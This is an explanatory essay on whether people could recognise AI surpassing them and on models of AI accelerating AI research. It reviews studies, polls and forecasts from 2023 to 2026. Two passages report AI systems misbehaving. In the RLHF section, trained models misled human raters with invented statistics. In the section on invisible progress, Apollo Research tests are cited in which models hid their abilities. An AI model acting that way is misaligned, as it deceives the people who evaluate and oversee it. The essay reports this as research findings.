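A dropped plate is also weak evidence about a robot's intelligence unless the cause is known, since the robot's fingers may have no sense of touch or its motors may be too slow. Researchers could check for such hardware limits by having a person operate the same robot remotely, with the same cameras and the same delay. If the person can clear the table and the AI can't, the hardware is not the obstacle, but if the person also fails, it probably is.

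### Practical obstacles or a missing ability

On one reading of this evidence, AI mostly lacks ordinary things like access, context, tools and practice, and developers are supplying them one after another. The record since 2025 supports this reading. Second Thoughts' *GPT-5*, written when that model came out, argued that AI able to pursue long-term goals independently in the real world seemed further off than it had 16 months earlier. Within about 15 months of that post, the best agents went from completing almost no freelance projects acceptably to completing two in five.

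Progress also seems to be broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks, and collected more than 60,000 evaluations. They found that AI was improving continuously across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. The tasks were all text-based and a language model could plausibly attempt them, so the study can't show whether AI is improving in the same way at other tasks.

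On the other reading, AI lacks something general, perhaps good judgment about what matters or the ability to learn from experience on the job, and high scores on everything else make this hard to see. Astra's mistaken discovery and the agents that defended their weak papers with caveats look like examples of the same fault. Newer models don't always have less of it. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, a weakness he thought models no longer had. He described it as having very high intelligence and "very low wisdom". This is one reviewer's impression of one model, and other companies' models may not have the problem.

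The two readings predict different results if an AI starts a job that no developer trained it for, with the files, software, colleagues to ask and three months that a new employee would get. If the obstacles are practical, most of its early failures should disappear and its work should be clearly better in the third month than in the first. If something general is missing, it should keep making the same kinds of mistakes, and make them in unrelated jobs too.

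The study by Kirgis and colleagues came fairly close to this for six days. The agents had money, tools and time to spare and still failed, which favors the second reading for the models of mid-2026. The study can't show whether the fault extends beyond research or is shrinking. The team plans to use more papers and newer models, including Fable 5. If a model with no special training in planning research began to produce papers that the original authors would accept, it would be hard to argue that judgment was the missing ability.

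## Whether people can recognise an ability greater than their own

A paper's authors can judge a model's attempt at the same question as long as they understand the question better than the model does. If the model understood it better, they might reject a good idea because they couldn't follow it, or accept a bad one because it sounded clever.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) recalls that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol surprised Go commentators. Nobody could be sure from the move alone whether it was brilliant or a mistake. AlphaGo won, which at least showed that the move had not lost it the game.

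Superior ability is much easier to recognise in some tasks than in others. When an answer can be checked, the judge can be far less able than the solver. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. In a contest, spectators can see who won without understanding how, though they may need many games to tell skill from luck. There is no such check or score for a legal strategy or a new interpretation of the French Revolution, so judges have to rely on their own understanding, which may not be enough if the author is much better than they are.

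### Answers that sound right

Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate or compare answers, then making the model more likely to give the kind those people liked. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards a wrong answer as much as a right one if the raters can't tell the difference.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

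| Task and source of rewards | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewards based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewards based on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewards for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training hardly changed how often the models were right. In the first row, the readers' verdicts after training were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics, among other things. Its faulty programs often passed the few tests the students wrote.

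Later work has weakened this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the passages too short. By an AI model's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that assigned the rewards received no passage at all. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, but it has little chance to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults in the second of the three settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They didn't repeat the experiment with human judges.

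The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. It still shows that readers can accept most wrong answers, but these readers had little time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), which takes about a quarter of an hour to read. Other people had established the right answers by reading without a time limit. Extra time might not be enough to check the answers of a system that knew more than any human.

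### Two AIs that argue

One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Its inventors hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, giving an advantage to the copy arguing for the truth.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. The researchers wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges picked the claim they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Other judges heard from a single copy, which argued for the true claim in some sessions and the false one in others.

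| Procedure | Correct before | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual verdicts | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped, but individual judges were still not far above the 50 per cent accuracy expected from guessing. They started below 50 per cent, and Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people. With a group that small, the true rate after debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47 to 67 per cent, so the experiment is stronger evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs than that it made people good judges.

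Verdicts reached by vote were more accurate than those of individual judges. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, since 63.0 per cent of judges in the groups that discussed the debate were right before the discussion and 62.2 per cent were right after it. Judges also had some sense of when they were likely to be right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but judges were that confident in only 28 per cent of verdicts.

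AI models did much better on these questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got 93 per cent right without reading a debate, and Carro and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 as the debater because it was more capable than the AI judges. The people were therefore probably judging arguments from a system that could answer nearly all the questions correctly, yet they were right less than 60 per cent of the time. They would have done far better by accepting Gemini's answers, but they would have needed a reason to trust them.

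Debate may work less well as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four games in which weaker AIs supervised stronger ones. Debate worked best at any given gap, but every method had less success as the supervised system became stronger. The paper also cites a finding that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize but are also better critics. If critics improve faster than answers become harder to criticize, people with AI help may be able to keep up for a long time.

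The truth doesn't always have the advantage that debate needs, either. Carro and colleagues also set up panels of seven AI judges, who read a debate and then discussed it. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. On panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, so the truth did have an advantage. Human groups may behave differently from both kinds of panel.

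### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also become better judges by learning from the stronger system. In a 2025 journal paper, Schut and her colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. They searched its internal calculations for patterns that corresponded to ideas about how to play, and kept the ideas that were unusual in human games and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles.

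| Grandmaster | Chose AlphaZero's move before | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player improved by one puzzle, and the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, since no other grandmasters did the puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the study measured whether the players agreed with AlphaZero more often, not whether they won more games. The players also failed to learn at least one of the ideas.

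Even so, this is encouraging evidence that people can learn some superhuman knowledge once somebody extracts it and turns it into lessons. It is harder to say how much, because Schut and colleagues deliberately selected ideas that looked teachable, and their students were among the people best prepared to learn them.

The grandmasters also had a good reason to take AlphaZero's strange moves seriously, because they knew how well it played. Mathematicians would have a similar reason to study a proof that a computer had verified, even if nobody fully understood it yet. If an AI proposed an equally strange way to run a central bank, economists wouldn't know whether the idea was brilliant or nonsense, and perhaps few of them would spend months finding out.

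### The same work with a different label

Even people who can recognize good work may change their minds when they learn that AI made it. PsyPost describes sixteen experiments, with 27,491 people, on how readers respond to creative writing by ChatGPT. Readers rated the same text lower when the researchers told them a machine had written it. Reading about AI's impressive abilities beforehand didn't reliably reduce this penalty, and neither did giving the program a name and a gender. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, describing the work as a collaboration between a person and AI didn't reduce it either.

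Readers can reasonably care whether a poem about grief comes from someone who has grieved, but this makes their ratings a poor measure of how well AI can write. Marking text down because it is labeled as AI is harder to defend when the writing is more practical. *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, by Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, used rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive writing. Raters couldn't tell AI text from human text in a blind test, but they favored text labeled as human by more than 30 per cent on the study's preference score.

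Labels may have smaller effects in visual art. A meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij combined studies of how people respond to art when they know AI was involved.

| Kind of response | Studies | Measured effects | Average effect of knowing AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, such as color and brightness | 6 | 16 | Small, negative |
| Emotion, such as beauty and liking | 27 | 94 | Small, negative |
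| Meaning, such as intent and skill | 26 | 49 | Moderate, negative |

By a common convention, a small effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation and a moderate one about half. Suppose two people rate the same picture, and the first believes that AI made it while the second believes that a person did. If ratings follow a bell curve, the second would give the higher rating about 56 per cent of the time with a small effect and 64 per cent with a moderate one, compared with 50 per cent if there were no bias.

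A bias of this size could hide an AI's narrow lead but probably not a wide one. In the blind test of literary style, general readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing for quality 70 per cent of the time. If a moderate bias applied to that comparison, labelling the texts accurately would have reduced the figure to very roughly 57 per cent.

Some people would hesitate to rely on AI alone even if it had proved better than a person. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human, 3 per cent would rely on AI alone, 14 per cent would rely on a person alone, and 81 per cent wanted both. Using both is sensible if the person catches the AI's mistakes, but if the person mostly overrules the AI when it is right, the combination will be worse than the AI alone. Chess players eventually found that adding a human no longer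 helped, but they could test this by counting wins.

### Whether progress has become invisible

Most people know AI from what it does for them and from the news, not from taking part in blind comparisons or trying to read proofs. In January 2025 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that this gave the public a badly outdated picture of AI.

Lovely pointed out that AI was improving quickly at graduate-level science and real programming problems, which most users never ask about. They still saw chatbots make silly mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". They could easily conclude that progress had stalled, especially since many mainstream outlets didn't mention OpenAI's o3 in the weeks after it was announced in December 2024. Lovely feared that politicians would stop paying attention and be unprepared for what came next. He also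 cited tests by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, in which some models hid their abilities after being strongly instructed to pursue a goal. If models did this in ordinary use, experts might underestimate them too.

By 2026, most people did not think AI was standing still, as they should have if its progress were invisible. In a YouGov poll in May, 51 per cent of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected (Çelebi, 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 per cent called its development too fast and 8 per cent too slow (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). People may call progress "too fast" because they dislike where it is going, so the May figure is better evidence that they have noticed it.

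But many of them may have noticed it only in the news. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they had used AI, but only 23 per cent used it regularly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, and the most common answer was chatbots, at 29 per cent. Lovely was probably right that few people see the most impressive work for themselves. He seems to have underestimated how much they would hear about it, though the news also changed a great deal after he wrote.

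People who know that AI is improving may still not think it is smarter than they are. In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American adults to compare AI with people.

| Comparison | AI is better | AI is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking, against the average person | 33% | 29% |
| Thinking, against the average college professor | 30% | 29% |
| Questions that require factual knowledge | 44% | 18% |
| Questions that require complex reasoning | 33% | 28% |
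| Questions that require creativity | 25% | 37% |

Another 25 per cent thought that AI and the average person were about equally good at thinking. Two months before the poll, OpenAI's model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, yet only a third of Americans thought AI was better than people at complex reasoning. The respondents weren't necessarily wrong, since one result in geometry doesn't show how well AI reasons about other things.

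The answers also depend on more than AI's abilities. The share who said that AI thinks better than the average toddler was 45 points higher than the share who said it thinks worse, which means that more than a quarter did not say it thinks better. Some of them presumably doubt that a machine thinks at all. The answers also varied with people's opinions of the humans being compared with AI. Democrats and Republicans were both much more likely to say that AI is smarter than members of the other party than to say it is smarter than members of their own.

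People who use AI a lot rated it higher on all three kinds of question. That fits Lovely's argument if heavy users see abilities that others miss, but it would also happen if people who already admire AI use it more. The poll can't distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could do that by having people who rarely use AI work with it on difficult tasks for a few months, then asking them the same questions again.

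### When people would notice

People would notice AI's superiority almost at once where they can check the result themselves. A shop owner can see that a program has stopped losing orders without understanding how it works. People would also notice soon where they trust the checker, as they trust mathematicians and proof checkers.

People would notice later in fields such as investment, where results take time and depend partly on luck. If an AI made the right decision 60 per cent of the time and a human expert 55 per cent, someone would need to see about 1,500 decisions by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. At ten major decisions a year, that would take 150 years. If the AI were right 90 per cent of the time, about 25 decisions each would be enough, which would take two and a half years. People could therefore miss a modest lead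 for a very long time, but they would probably notice a huge one within a few years, or sooner if many users compared their results.

In some fields, no later result can show whether a judgment was right. If an AI understood *Hamlet* or the ethics of punishment better than any human, people would have to rely on their own judgment to recognise it. They might trust the AI because it had been right whenever they could check, much as patients trust a doctor whose reasoning they can't follow. But AI's abilities are uneven. Go programs that could beat any champion still lost to a trick that amateurs can learn, so an excellent record in mathematics is only limited evidence about an AI's judgment in ethics. Some people might defer to the AI anyway while others refused, and neither group could point to a result to convince the other.

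## Models of AI speeding up AI research

If AI greatly speeds up AI research, people will have less time to notice that AI has overtaken them. Researchers have tried to work out whether this would cause a runaway acceleration or only a temporary burst.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, and that the machines it designed could design even better ones. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

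*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and argues that the explosion may not follow. Good's premises imply that machines keep getting better, but not that this happens quickly. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took twice as long as the last, the first four would take 15 years and the fifth another 16. Good needed a further premise, that each generation of machines speeds up design work by more than the difficulty of that work has grown. Later models try to quantify that premise.

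Good also assumed a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which is more than his argument needs. A machine that excelled only at AI research could start the same process, so AI might begin to improve itself rapidly before it surpassed people in general.

### A feedback model in two equations

Let S be the level of AI software, measured so that doubling S lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. Let R be the total amount of research done so far. Once AI does all the research, a simple model of the feedback is:

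S = R^r

research done per year = k × S

Here k is a constant, and the exponent r is called the returns to research. Doubling the total amount of research makes the software four times as good if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

To double S, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it. Compared with the previous doubling, the time needed changes by a factor of:

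2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r = 2 and one doubling takes 100 researcher-years, the next takes about 141. Twice as many researchers can do that work in 71 per cent of the time the previous doubling took. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | New research needed, compared with the last doubling | Time needed, compared with the last doubling | Length of the tenth doubling |
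|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | about 7 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 6 months |
| 1.4 | 1.64 times | 0.82 times | 1 month |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 8 days |

When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. With r = 2, all the doublings, including the first, would take 3.4 times as long as the first alone, or less than 21 months. No real software can improve without limit, so r would have to fall below 1 at some point. The model can't predict whether that would happen after three doublings or thirty.

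Even with r below 1, there could be a large burst of progress at the beginning, because automation would suddenly add a huge number of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI could run 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range of 2 to 200 million. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. The estimate divides the number of tokens OpenAI has the computing power to generate each day, about 10^13, by the number models produce on a task that allows them up to eight hours, about 500,000. It assumes that expert AI researchers would need no more computing power than today's models and that OpenAI would leave none for its customers.

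### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research grew. If software doubled three times while total research doubled twice, r was about 1.5.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects measurements of software progress. From 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. This figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run. Forethought estimated that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and judged that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1.

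Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), using the number of published papers to measure research. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent range for language models is about 1.1 to 3.2, but the lower ends for the other two fields are 0.7 and 0.4. If r were 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the one before, and if it were 3.2, each would take 0.6 times as long.

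Ho and Whitfill don't put much trust in these figures. Language models use ideas from other fields, such as computer vision, so papers about language leave out some of the research behind them. They also tried counting OpenAI's own resources. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its computing power about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, as they suggest, r is about 0.96. That predicts a slow fizzle instead of the explosion predicted by counting papers.

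Chan and colleagues used the estimates based on papers to calculate how full automation would affect progress. In their model, doubling the number of researchers does not necessarily double the rate of progress. They assume that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, as it does now, and that each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

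For much of that time, the acceleration would look modest from outside. By the same arithmetic, AI would make only about 17 months' worth of progress in the first 12 months. But after the 17th month, infinitely many doublings would follow within two months. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at that point, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

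Their calculation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider more than a doubling of speed unrealistic, and researchers often duplicate each other's work. If twice as many researchers doubled the speed, and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. If they made progress only 1.4 times as fast, the acceleration would take 44 months. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, so they leave out any immediate jump from adding millions of researchers.

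### What extra researchers can't speed up

The biggest dispute about these models is over computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to the final training of models. If software improves but a company gets no more chips, the number of AI researchers it can run grows faster than the number of experiments they can do.

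Ho and Whitfill consider a case where computing power has two thirds of the weight and its supply is fixed. Doubling the number of researchers then increases effective research by only 26 per cent, which cuts r to a third of its value. Their highest central estimate falls from 1.9 to about 0.63, and progress would slow under all their central estimates. Chan and colleagues quote the uncorrected range of 1.2 to 1.9 because they treat computing power as a separate obstacle on which the evidence is mixed.

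Most of the evidence on whether extra researchers can make up for limited computing power comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which examines how AI companies combine the two. The answer depends on how big a useful experiment has to be. If people can learn what they need from small models, researchers can largely substitute for computing power. If ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones, companies have to test them at nearly full size, and extra researchers help very little. More efficient software would not solve this problem, because it would reduce the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size but also let the largest models grow. Whitfill and Wu can't tell from their data which case is right.

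Some evidence suggests that software progress depends on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found that efficiency in the first stage of training grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the best ideas may therefore help only if companies keep adding chips. The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months. Assuming a fixed supply of chips is useful for isolating the effect of software, but the supply is unlikely to stay fixed.

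Training also takes time. A large training run can last three months or more, but in the example with r = 2 and a first doubling of six months, the fourth doubling would take only about two months. Companies could keep improving a model after its main training run, or find ways to train faster, but nobody knows how much this would help. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that progress can't become infinite within a finite period unless the time needed to go once around the loop rapidly shrinks toward zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential if that time stayed fixed, for example if a new generation arrived every three months and the improvements were twofold, fourfold and then sixteenfold.

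Data might run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can generate their own training data for tasks with checkable answers. In biology, though, they may have to wait for laboratory results, because extra AI researchers can't make cells grow much faster.

The last obstacle is any step that still needs a person. Even if AI did 80 per cent of the work instantly, the whole job would go only five times as fast if people took as long as before over the rest. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has run into this limit with code review. If AI learned to review code well enough, another step would become the slowest.

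### What the companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measures of how much of their research AI does. They show rapid change, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| What Anthropic measured | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code that AI wrote | low single digits, January 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
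| How often Claude's choice in a research decision beat a person's | 50%, models released in 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

Claude "leads" a piece of work if it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's agents needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes the company's systems as routinely completing work that would take its staff days.

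None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. That is consistent with its other numbers. If the 26 per cent of research that Claude leads took no time, and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. If they are right, and labor has a third of the weight in research, total research effort would increase only about 1.6-fold.

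The engineers may well be wrong, since people are often poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Earlier figures on software also showed that writing far more code doesn't necessarily lead to far more finished products. The companies are also measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. A company may want investors to believe its research is highly automated and regulators to believe people are still in charge, so it isn't clear which way the figures would be biased.

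Even people who accept these numbers disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Two members of Cunningham's group explain in a note for METR (2026) that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which clearly exists. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make progress faster than exponential. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the term means an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet" and that this outcome isn't inevitable.

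### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They try to find out whether doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, as the model with two equations assumes.

They measure AI's abilities with Epoch's Capabilities Index. On past evidence, doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points. They set r at about 1, because software efficiency and the resources for research have both been roughly tripling each year. The acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, which they calculate as an increase of about 15 per cent for each point.

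To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave researchers no clear benefit and that newer models make researchers four times as productive, as the engineers said. On these assumptions, each point raises productivity by 9 per cent, which is too little for a self-sustaining acceleration. At 15 per cent per point, the 16-point gain would have made researchers about nine times as productive.

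This result could easily change with better data. In one estimate they cite, software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research resources still only tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 per cent, so AI would already have passed it. But if engineers are only twice as productive, not four times, the actual effect is only 4 per cent per point.

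The effect could also have grown over time, which the average wouldn't show. Cunningham and colleagues think each point helps researchers more than it used to, since a slightly better model is little use until it can do real work. If the effect had risen steadily from zero and averaged 9 per cent, it would now be about 18 per cent, which is above the threshold. They conclude that feedback loops aren't yet strong enough but seem to be getting stronger. In their METR note, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

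Chan and colleagues published their more urgent paper on September 28, 2026, less than two weeks after the September version of Cunningham's. They argue that AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and that governments should prepare for an intelligence explosion before it starts. The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The employees of AI companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

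The two papers disagree less than they appear to. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier version of Cunningham's paper and accept that AI hasn't reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. Their prediction of a tenfold acceleration assumes full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues study systems that still work alongside people. AI may be unable to sustain an acceleration today but become able to once it does the whole job.

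Full automation might not be enough either, because if companies have to test ideas on very large models, millions of automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for computers. Chan and colleagues call for "more data to settle this question", and both papers ask companies to disclose how they split their research budgets between people, experiments and running automated researchers. A company could learn more by randomly giving some teams extra computing power and others extra AI labor, then comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

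### Fast progress that few people see

Faster AI research might not speed up everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve AI from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow ones. AI could become extraordinarily good at mathematics, programming and making other AI more efficient, but improve much more slowly at running a business or planning a clinical trial, which would make its abilities even more uneven.

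Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI finds a way to do one of them with almost none. The total computing power needed falls by half, then stops falling until somebody improves the other process. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests where this might happen. Agents can use little computing power to try thousands of prompts, or changes to the software around a model, but they may need a long experiment that uses far more to find out whether a change to the first stage of training works at full size. Early gains may therefore come from the easy parts, and people who extend the trend could expect far too much.

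A broad acceleration might also stay hidden at first. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and they don't have to publish most of the relevant figures. Ho and Whitfill warn that companies might devote their best models to AI research and focus less on selling them, so progress could speed up before most of the world knew about it. If the model with r = 2 were right, a six-month delay between finishing an AI model and releasing it would matter little at the start. A year and a half later, the systems the public was debating could be several doublings behind the ones the company was using.

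## Forecasts and scenarios of the transition

Published forecasts of when AI will overtake people run from 2027 to 2116. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and partly because they answered questions with very different standards for what counts as overtaking people.

### What the forecasters were asked

In October 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their combined answers gave this an even chance by 2047. It asked the others the same question about every occupation, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2116. The change of wording moved the date by 69 years, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can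 do every task can presumably do every occupation.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers to a more exact question. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked its standing panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labor. The answers are therefore forecasts of whether panelists will recognize AGI as well as of whether it will exist.

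The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of happening and, if it does, expected it in 2050; the superforecasters expected it in 2047. Quoting 2050 alone overstates the experts' confidence. Allowing for the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen, they gave AGI roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. Confusingly, a footnote to the institute's own post defines AGI differently, as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

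The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions with "general AI" in the title. The one on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on two written exams and learn an old video game. The stronger version requires a two-hour Turing test, high scores across many academic subjects, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. A system could reason better than every living scientist and still not meet the stronger criteria because it couldn't assemble the car.

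The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts different milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) roughly as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

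| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | October 2023 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | October 2023 | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
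| Metaculus | General AI, including the model car | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | November 2026 | probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

Definitions probably explain most of the gap between Metaculus's two dates, but they can't explain the gap between the institute's experts and the AI Futures Project. TED-AI is if anything a higher standard than the institute's AGI, since it has to beat the top experts, not just the 90th percentile. Yet Lifland and colleagues think TED-AI has a fair chance of arriving before 2028, while the institute's experts gave AGI about a one in five chance of arriving by 2039. Waiting for a product to go on sale and for a panel to agree might add a few years, but hardly a decade, so the two groups do expect different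 things to happen.

### Who has been right so far

The institute's panel predicted how long METR's 80 per cent time horizon would be by the end of 2026, with median answers between 3 and 4 hours. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. The median expert expected a horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. The experts were in effect predicting that growth would slow. If the horizon doubled every 4.2 months from May, it would pass 8 hours around the end of October 2026. At METR's slowest rate, a doubling every 196 days, it would do so around the end of January 2027.

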